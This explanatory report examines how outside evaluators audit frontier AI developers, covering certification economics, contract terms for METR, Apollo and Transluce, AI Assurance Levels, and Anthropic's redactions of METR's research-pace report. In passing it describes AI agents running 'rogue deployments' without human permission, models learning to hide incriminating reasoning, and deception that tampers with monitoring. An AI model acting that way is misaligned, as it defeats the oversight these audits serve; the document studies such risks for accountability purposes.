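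People are often less suspicious than the theory requires. In a laboratory game that Jin, Luca and Martin describe in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), players with private information disclosed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were not skeptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the players who withheld information predicted this accurately. A bank that buys a lot of software may get enough feedback to learn from, but the public will get very little about rare catastrophes, and might get it too late.

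Grossman concluded that if disclosure costs nothing, governments have no reason to require it. He urged "extreme caution" about this conclusion because the theorem behind it fails when disclosure is costly. He also thought a disclosure law could help when buyers don't know which questions to ask, as most people don't with AI.

He did propose a substitute for cases in which nobody can verify quality cheaply. A seller can offer a warranty against an event that everyone can observe afterwards, such as a breakdown. If the warranty covers the whole loss, the buyer no longer needs to know the quality, and a seller who offers less reveals that the product is poor. A developer could similarly promise compensation for specified harms. For ordinary failures, this might reassure a business customer more than a verdict would. It wouldn't work for the largest risks, because no company could pay for the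 damage.

### What a monopoly certifier would reveal

In the Bayesian example, the evaluator is either sound or captured. But an honest certifier can also choose to reveal almost nothing. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows when this is profitable.

In his model, a seller knows the quality of its product, and buyers don't. A single certifier, which wants to make as much money as possible, sets a fee and announces what it will reveal about the products it tests. According to *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020), which restates his assumptions, the seller chooses whether to take the test, buyers can see whether it did, and the certifier then discloses the result whether or not the seller likes it.

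Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100 to buyers, spread evenly, and nothing to their sellers. If the certifier reveals exact values for a flat fee, it earns the most by charging $25. Sellers with products worth more than $50 pay the fee, and the rest sell uncertified at an average price of $25. The certifier earns an average of $12.50 across all sellers in the market.

The certifier can earn much more by revealing only that a seller came to it. If buyers assume that any uncertified product is worthless, every seller needs the certificate. Certified products then sell for $50, the average value of all products, and the certifier can charge almost all of that. Buyers learn nothing from the certificate, and sellers pay for it to avoid the suspicion that refusing would bring.

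Some products should not be sold, because their owners value them more than buyers do. Lizzeri's certifier screens these out, so in his general result a monopoly certifier reveals only whether quality is above some minimal standard. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, quote his summary that the certifier reveals "only the minimal amount necessary to induce efficient trading behavior".

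A certificate that every seller obtains gives an outsider no reason to revise their estimate of the risk. An estimate of 10% stays at 10%, just as it would after a pass from an evaluator who is certainly captured, even though nobody has bribed this certifier or lied to anyone. An announcement that independent experts have evaluated a model could be equally uninformative if outsiders aren't told what would have made the model fail.

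Competition between certifiers can change the result. If a second certifier offers exact grades for a few dollars, the sellers with the best products will move to it, since they gain most from being told apart. Their departure lowers the average quality of products with the uninformative certificate, so the next-best sellers have a reason to leave too. This restarts the unravelling, and Lizzeri shows that competition can lead to full revelation. But this depends on buyers knowing what each certificate means. If they can't tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one, developers have an incentive to hire the lenient one.

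How much a certifier discloses also depends on how it charges. Pollrich and Strausz show that a monopolist who can charge more for a better grade earns just as much while disclosing everything. In the example, it would charge almost $80 to certify a product worth $80. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators proposed flat fees paid in advance, because fees that rose with the grade had rewarded credit rating agencies for inflating their ratings. Flat fees remove that incentive but give a profit-seeking certifier a reason to disclose less.

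Lizzeri's result also depends on the seller knowing its own quality. Haghpanah and colleagues point out that if the seller doesn't know, buyers learn nothing from its refusal to be tested, and the certifier in Lizzeri's model earns nothing. But they show that a certifier can still profit from such a seller if buyers cannot see whether a test took place and the seller may hide the score. The certifier's best choice is then a deliberately noisy test. They conclude that the existence of profitable certifiers is not evidence that certification benefits anyone else.

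This is too pessimistic for AI in one respect, because the quality of these products is fixed before certification, whereas an AI developer decides how much to spend on safety. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) models a seller who chooses the quality, and finds that having a certifier raises it, though not as much as full information would. Even an imperfect evaluator may therefore make systems safer.

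### Nonprofit evaluators

METR says that donations fund it, so it has no obvious reason to maximize fees. The profit motive in Lizzeri's model applies more directly to a consulting firm such as Accenture. Some of his other assumptions come closer to the position of a nonprofit evaluator:

| Assumption in Lizzeri's model | Does it hold for a nonprofit evaluator of AI? |
|---|---|
| The certifier maximizes its fees | No, though it may want to keep its access |
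| There is only one certifier | No, but few have deep access, and developers choose them |
| The seller knows its own quality | Partly, as developers are unsure of some risks themselves |
| The certifier measures quality accurately | No, especially for loss of control |
| The certifier announces its disclosure rule and keeps to it | Partly, since contracts may let the developer redact |
| Buyers see who took the test and always learn the result | Often the first, while the second depends on the contract |
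| Buyers assume the worst of anyone untested | Probably not |

The need for access could influence a nonprofit evaluator in roughly the way that fees influence a business. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to see the developer's models has a reason to write reports the developer will accept, and a developer is less likely to object to a vague report than to a precise one.

A nonprofit might have a better reason to be vague. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) finds that even a certifier whose only aim is to inform the public should withhold some of what it knows if certification is voluntary. Suppose again that quality runs evenly from 0 to 100, and that applying for a certificate takes time and trouble worth 40 points to a company. With exact grades, only companies above 80 apply. If the certifier reports only whether a company is above 50, those that pass have an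 average quality of 75, and the rest average 25. Passing is then worth 50 points, so every company above 50 applies. The public learns less about the best companies but more about the middling ones, and the average squared error of its estimates falls by about half.

METR's choice not to compare the four companies in its joint assessment fits this reasoning, since each could have declined to take part. Asseyer and Weksler reach a similar conclusion about for-profit certifiers. A certifier with a very precise standard can charge a high fee, but only some sellers will pay it, so a regulator who wants more information in the market may prefer a less precise standard. They point out that only about half of American municipal bonds carry a finely graded credit rating, while 96% of the American dishwasher market carries the much coarser Energy Star label.

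If developers cooperate only when verdicts are vague, compulsory evaluation should allow more exact ones. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels in wealthy countries gave fine or exact grades, while all 5 mandatory ones did. They caution that governments may tend to make labels mandatory where quality is easy to measure. A law could compel a developer to take part, but the evaluator would still have to work out how to measure loss of control.

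## How does a confidential evaluation of an AI company run?

A confidential evaluation usually has six stages. The developer and the evaluator agree on scope and terms, the developer grants access, and the evaluator collects evidence and writes a private report. The two sides then negotiate what the public may see, and the evaluator publishes. There is no standard procedure, so which side makes each decision varies by contract.

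The terms of confidential evaluations vary. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used documents, written answers and a staff interview to examine Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR also tested the companies' internal models.

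OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its own terms in detail. The broadest access belongs to the METR team that has worked inside Anthropic since October 2026. From the least access to the most, the arrangements compare as follows:

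| Arrangement | Access | Redaction | Veto | Delay | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report (2025) | Unredacted documents, written answers, one interview | Anthropic could remove confidential details but removed none | In effect yes, though informally meant only to stop leaks | Until Anthropic had checked the text | METR relies on donations |
| METR's four-company report (May 2026) | Internal models, their raw reasoning, unpublished data | Each company could remove or anonymize its own non-public information | None over the public report, but a company could leave silently | One week's notice | METR relies on donations |
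| OpenAI's pilots (November 2026) | On-site work with selected models, records and staff | OpenAI can ask for removal of confidential information | Transluce has editorial control but cannot publish results on internal-only models | OpenAI wants time to fix problems first | Transluce takes none, and OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| METR's team inside Anthropic (from October 2026) | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can require removal of some sensitive information | None | Time for Anthropic to make redactions | METR relies on donations |

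### Agreeing on scope and terms

These developers all took part voluntarily and could refuse any term, so they had more say than the evaluators over scope. OpenAI set out its preferences early, publishing four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Each evaluator then got its own subject. METR's is OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some outcomes over others). Terms quoted by Mowshowitz let METR set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for that run.

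An evaluation with a narrow scope can be accurate but easy to misread. A good result for one training run is little evidence about the next, and a customer who reads that METR assessed OpenAI may not notice the limit. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have "very narrow scopes to their access". METR organized its four-company exercise around whole companies instead, and designed it to be repeated periodically rather than whenever a company releases a model.

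Scope also determines who benefits. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an insurer or a government would learn much less from it than from an assessment written for outsiders.

The parties also have to agree on when the evaluation happens and how long it lasts. Transluce has six weeks. A team of six from Apollo Research has four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). If the dates are fixed, a developer can prepare for the visit and change its systems afterwards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents. It also recommends that both sides settle access rights,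 security rules, the evaluator's independence and legal protections in advance. A company that already knows about a bad finding has more reason to bargain over these terms.

The developer may also be able to reject individual evaluators. Each member of Transluce's embedded team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary precautions for people who will see trade secrets, but a company could use the same power to keep out a known critic.

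Payment is less contentious in these cases than it might have been. Transluce and its staff accept no money from OpenAI, which supplies computing power, devices and a temporary workspace. According to its list of updates, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

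### Granting access

The developer controls access throughout the evaluation. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access as its work proceeds, and OpenAI decides on each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators get the access they request by default, unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors, like financial auditors, to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

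Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models using their own methods. Embedded evaluators can see much more than a model's answers. Their access is sometimes called "employee-like", a loose phrase because employees differ in what they can see. Charnock and colleagues define it as access comparable to that of staff who do similar risk assessments or of senior alignment researchers. The access Anthropic announced in October comes close to this definition. Six people from METR can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as the company's own risk team, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and a workspace.

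Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can see its internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Too little access can leave an honest evaluator unable to answer the main question. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

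Wide access increases the risk that secrets leak. In 2025 Anthropic at first shared its draft with only a small team inside METR. Besides supervision and limits on working for competitors, Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and restricting what they take off the premises. But supervision can also expose the tests to the developer, and Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the developer cannot observe or influence them. An evaluator working on the developer's devices, in its building, needs some way to keep its questions private.

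### Collecting evidence

The evaluator has more control at this stage than at any other, though it can work only with what the developer has opened up. Charnock and colleagues divide the evidence into infrastructure that evaluators can test directly, staff they can question, and documents they can read. Testing shows how safeguards work in practice but can disrupt live systems. Staff know things that nobody wrote down, but they may censor themselves when an evaluator is present. Documents let an evaluator check the developer's reasoning, but they can omit awkward facts, and lawyers may hesitate to share them because a court could later order their disclosure.

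METR's 2025 review shows why an evaluator needs more than one kind of information. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of its risk report, an internal critique by one of its own teams, and the evidence behind an earlier safety decision. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its conclusions would depend on and asked the company to confirm or deny each, with a brief explanation. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. Another was that METR had heard about any unusual feature that would substantially change what the model could do.

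One question on the checklist was whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, since a model penalized for what it writes while reasoning may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. Without the follow-up question, METR could have published a conclusion based on a mistake that neither side had noticed.

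METR had less success checking Anthropic's answers with individual employees. It got permission to interview staff who had not seen the company's responses, and Anthropic invited volunteers over Slack, but METR interviewed only one person before it published. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into the models, though it could judge whether the figures fitted the rest of the evidence.

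Apollo Research's contract with OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, bars Apollo from publishing information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers and OpenAI from office rumor, but it also gives OpenAI some control over undocumented facts that only its employees know.

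NPR also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried employee therefore cannot raise concerns with the evaluators confidentially. METR took a more open approach in 2025 by asking Anthropic to make the checklist available internally, so that employees could read what the company had told METR.

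### Writing the private report

The developer usually sees the findings before publication and can respond by correcting errors and fixing problems. An early version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's risk report. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. Anthropic had addressed many of the original issues by revising the risk report, so the public got a better one.

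The evaluator decides what its report concludes, but the developer can dispute any sentence, and readers do not see the earlier drafts. METR says that Anthropic's review of the text did not change its conclusions or tone. METR acknowledges a subtler influence in its four-company report, where its need for good working relationships with companies affected its judgment calls. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Any careful author would drop such claims, but an evaluator might apply that test more strictly to claims that would annoy the developer.

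A developer can also ignore a private report. As a partial remedy, Transluce gives its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, after first raising them with its OpenAI contact and the company's executives. Charnock and colleagues propose making a senior employee formally accountable for the response and requiring the company to publish which recommendations it will adopt. They would eventually have evaluators take particularly serious concerns to a government body as a last resort. None of these measures helps if the committee or the government is unwilling to act.

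### Negotiating what to disclose

The developer's interests are most likely to conflict with the reader's when non-public facts are being removed from the report. The developer normally decides which facts must be removed, and the evaluator decides how hard to resist.

In 2025, Anthropic let METR read its risk report with and without the planned redactions and invited it to comment publicly on them. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether Anthropic had weighed them reasonably against the public interest, and whether the removed material affected any disagreement between the two organizations. METR found the redactions reasonable but recommended that Anthropic summarize some redacted information about how its models differed, and Anthropic added a description to the public version. METR then had to submit its own review to Anthropic under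 their nondisclosure agreement. They had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check the review for confidential information, not approve its conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes.

METR had more independence in the four-company exercise. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report that did not need the companies' approval, though they could still remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says several interesting supporting details were redacted without a note. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

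METR says it keeps the right, under the principles for risk assessments it published in October 2026, to disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers no longer have to guess whether a report with no marked redactions is complete, though METR still judges which redactions were significant.

At least one older contract remained in force after the new principles. Later that month, Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of part of Anthropic's August risk report under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto publication and redact anything. Anthropic used neither power. Meanwhile, METR's embedded team at Anthropic could publish without a company veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Two evaluations by the same nonprofit at the same company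 can therefore deserve different amounts of trust, so readers have to check the terms of each.

The limits on what a company may redact matter as much as the absence of a veto. For METR's November review of another part of the same risk report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so such a right lets the company decide how much to redact. Anthropic used this right that month to remove most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of the company's research pace. Apollo's terms with OpenAI have a better limit. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable.

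Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The board committee will get the results about such models, but Transluce has agreed not to publish them. A note saying that results were redacted cannot fully make up for this restriction, because outsiders can test a released model themselves, at least to some extent, but depend completely on an evaluator for an internal one.

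### Leaving without anyone knowing

A company in METR's four-company exercise could avoid the negotiation altogether by leaving. METR says in a footnote that participants could "exit silently from the pilot" at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. METR's executive summary names four participants but does not say how many started, so readers cannot tell whether a missing company was never invited, declined, or left after seeing what METR had found.

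An example with invented figures shows how this can mislead. Suppose 100 companies begin an evaluation and 20 of them have a serious safety problem. Half of those 20 leave when they see their private reports. So do 8 of the other 80, for innocent reasons such as a lack of staff time. Then:

share with a problem among companies that finish = 10 / 82 ≈ 12%

share with a problem among companies that leave = 10 / 18 ≈ 56%

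A reader who assumes that the companies that finished the evaluation are typical will estimate that 12% of companies have the problem, when 20% do. If departures were public, the reader would estimate a 56% chance that a company that left has the problem. When companies leave silently, the reader can't distinguish them from companies that never joined, just as the reader can't distinguish systems whose results were suppressed from systems that nobody evaluated.

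The effect on METR's actual report was probably smaller, because few companies build such models and the makers of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all stayed. METR thought that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made these deployments highly robust. If a company with worse problems left, the first conclusion still holds but may understate the risk. The second conclusion applies only to the companies that stayed.

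The option to leave can influence a report even if no company uses it, because an evaluator that presses too hard may lose a participant. But METR was asking four competitors to join an untested process, and some might have refused without that option. METR could have kept the option and published how many companies began, but with so few candidates, readers might have guessed who left, which a hesitant company would presumably want to avoid. METR says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure.

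### Publishing

Once the two sides have agreed on the redactions, the evaluator normally controls the wording, though the developer may still influence the timing. METR sent the four companies a draft a week before it planned to publish, to notify them rather than to seek approval, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. The report appeared on May 19, about nine weeks after the end of the period it assessed. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the coming months, so the report's reassurance was already becoming outdated when it was published.

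In its September principles, OpenAI asks for time to fix findings before publication, and its November protocols include "responsible disclosure periods". Security researchers commonly give software companies such a period so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before the company fixes it. That is a good reason to delay publishing a specific weakness in a safeguard, but not a general judgment that risk is too high. Without a fixed deadline, a developer could keep asking for more time. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would make a long delay easier to notice.

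An evaluator can also publish the conditions it worked under. Apollo Research considers this essential and obtained OpenAI's agreement that it could publicly explain the limits of its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will describe its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Such a description shows readers which questions the evaluator could not have answered, although it cannot supply the missing evidence.

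### AI Assurance Levels

Reading the terms of every contract is a lot to ask of a customer or legislator, so Brundage and colleagues offer four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) as a shorthand for how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. The levels do not measure how safe a company is, and an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
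|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of a model, some internal information, company statements | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between written policy and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff in several departments | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
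| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full model internals, training data and computing records, with authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware and short-notice inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

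Brundage and colleagues consider the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The main difference is that an auditor at AAL-1 largely relies on what the company tells it, while an auditor at AAL-2 gathers most of the evidence directly, for example by rerunning a sample of the company's tests to see whether they happened as described.

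By these criteria, METR's 2025 review was closest to AAL-1. It lasted about two months and relied heavily on Anthropic's own statements, although METR also read internal documents of a kind more typical of AAL-2. METR's team inside Anthropic has the access needed to reach AAL-2 if it examines enough of the company. AAL-3 would require several accredited auditors and an oversight body that receives unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself.

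OpenAI's pilots are harder to assign to a level because the levels combine depth with breadth. METR may study one training run in considerable detail but learn little about the rest of the company. Such an evaluation is too narrow for AAL-2 but too deep for AAL-1. Anyone relying on it needs to know which question it addressed as well as its level.

None of these arrangements is known to give a rival developer enough assurance to trust a pacing commitment. The rival has to know that the other company is not secretly training a larger model, and an AAL-2 audit cannot rule that out. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-3 auditor to detect most large hidden training runs if it has reliable records of the company's computing use. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 if significant investment began soon. They think agreements between governments, such as one between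 the United States and China, may require AAL-4.

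## What happened when Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence?

On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers about the redactions. Three weeks later, a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full report, and Anthropic refused.

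The pace of research matters for safety because a model that helps build its successor gives people less time to find problems with either model.

### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

Chan and Huamani's Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reports that Anthropic invited METR to do the work. The work ran from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied the company's own figures for headcount, computing power, benchmark scores and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units of text companies use to meter model use), and METR used most of them to analyze the data.

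METR called the access unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The list includes measurements from both main stages of training, figures for the computing power used in each area, forecasts for a future model, and benchmark scores for models that Anthropic uses only internally.

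METR saw the scores of these unreleased models but did not use the models. Brinsa reports that it neither requested nor received access to them, which fits METR's own list. METR had tested internal models for its four-company report in May, so relying on scores here looks like a choice of method. Records are the natural place to look for the pace of research, and a few weeks of testing a model would reveal little about how fast Anthropic had built it. But without the models, METR could not rerun a benchmark to check Anthropic's score.

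One of the most useful records was the date a model became available to most Anthropic employees. With that date, METR could put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as released ones.

Anthropic could decline individual requests, although Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. Anthropic also narrowed the scope partway through. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic was therefore not suppressing a finding, though it presumably knew its own figures. Outsiders know the figures are missing only because METR disclosed the omission. A government or rival developer trying to judge whether Anthropic's safety work is keeping up with its research would have wanted them more than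 most of what the report contains.

METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### About twice as fast

Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task, such as fixing a known bug, has clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. The team was not unanimous, Brinsa reports, and it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

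The main published support for this estimate is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks into one score because a single benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

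That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers the error in each model's score but not METR's choices about which models to include and how to fit the trend. Under other assumptions, for example about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. At 1.1 times, a year's work would produce about 13 months of progress at the earlier pace, which would be hard to distinguish from no acceleration, while at 2.9 times it would produce almost three years' worth.

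When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz adds that, based only on released models, one could argue for a steady rate with a single jump at Claude Mythos. The unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely.

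METR then had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed heavily in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, that means that if the overall rate has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without the extra help from AI. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

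One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji on how much the most capable internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Employees could be right about their own speed even if the company's models are improving only twice as fast, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for a training run to finish.

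METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further.

### What Anthropic removed

METR disclosed at the top of its report that Anthropic had used its redaction rights. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items are key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (the improvement a developer gets from better methods with the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says the table and its notes elsewhere in the report cover every redaction important to its conclusions. But it found some redactions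 hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

The redactions seem to have weakened METR's account of why models are improving faster, and whether that will continue, more than its measurement of past progress. A benchmark index can show the acceleration without explaining it. Estimates of algorithmic progress would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts bear on whether the acceleration will last.

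The published numbers support this reading. The benchmark analysis alone gives 1.9, with alternatives from 1.1 to 2.9. After seeing everything, METR settled on about 2 and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. These ranges do not measure quite the same thing, but a reader with only the benchmark analysis would have reached a similar estimate and been nearly as unsure of it.

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case. He also says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and if so, something they saw changed their minds. METR is more guarded, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Who interprets such ambiguous evidence matters a great deal, and outsiders got only METR's interpretation.

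Anthropic justified the redactions on the grounds that the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, made this argument on X, Brinsa reports, while acknowledging that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The argument is more convincing for some of the withheld material than for the rest. Competitors could save a lot of work if they learned which bottlenecks Anthropic had overcome, and how. Knowing Anthropic's overall rate of algorithmic progress would show them that faster progress was possible but not how to achieve it, and METR's headline estimate had already revealed that much.

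Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can tell how much of the redacted text is of each kind. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, so its mild language doesn't necessarily mean it was satisfied.

Companies can also change their minds about what is too sensitive to publish. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The loss measures how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training. Kaplan wrote that labs rarely share such data and that he was responding in kind to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's curve in November.

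METR saw measurements from pretraining during its assessment, but it is unclear whether Anthropic's redactions included the curve. If they did, Anthropic kept the curve secret for a month, then disclosed it because a competitor had done so first. Either way, the curve does not settle METR's question, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code.

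### What a reader can check

The main findings differ in how much of the case for them is public:

| Finding | What a reader can examine | What a reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR's interval, its alternative assumptions, and the scores of released models | Anthropic's scores for unreleased models |
| Progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled | The benchmark part of the case | How METR weighed the benchmarks against redacted measures |
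| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Some staff comments and polls, which conflict | METR's judgment and the redacted evidence behind it |
| AI does not yet make major contributions alone | What METR reports from its interviews | Whether those interviews give a fair picture |
| No observed bottleneck would stop further acceleration | Very little | The analysis of bottlenecks and the forecasts |

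The benchmark estimate requires little trust in METR but a fair amount in Anthropic. Readers can see the unreleased models as points on a chart and can dispute the trend METR drew through them. However, they cannot rerun the tests, and METR did not do so. If Anthropic made a mistake in the scores it supplied, readers would be misled even if they were right to trust METR.

A reader who wants to know whether the acceleration will continue has to rely more on METR's judgment than on Anthropic's arithmetic. That question is the hardest to check, and a legislator deciding whether to restrict the use of AI in AI research cares more about it than about the exact rate in October.

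A suspicious reader also can't easily tell which way to adjust the estimate. An evaluator that favored the developer would normally play down a danger, but it isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred here. Chan and Huamani point out that during the assessment, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Research moving at twice its old speed may attract investors and supports Amodei's warning, but it is also awkward for a company whose chief executive wants everyone to go slower. METR's finding is therefore not clearly unwelcome, so a reader cannot give it the extra weight that bad news from a friendly evaluator would deserve.

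### The committee's letters

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had been holding an inquiry into AI since October. According to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on November 18. Its chapter on gaps in regulation has sections on the lack of statutory powers to access models and on independent verification of safety claims.

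On November 27 the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the complete METR report. The letter gave the company until December 4 to supply it or explain each redaction, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*. The committee had to ask Anthropic because METR could not release the missing parts on its own authority.

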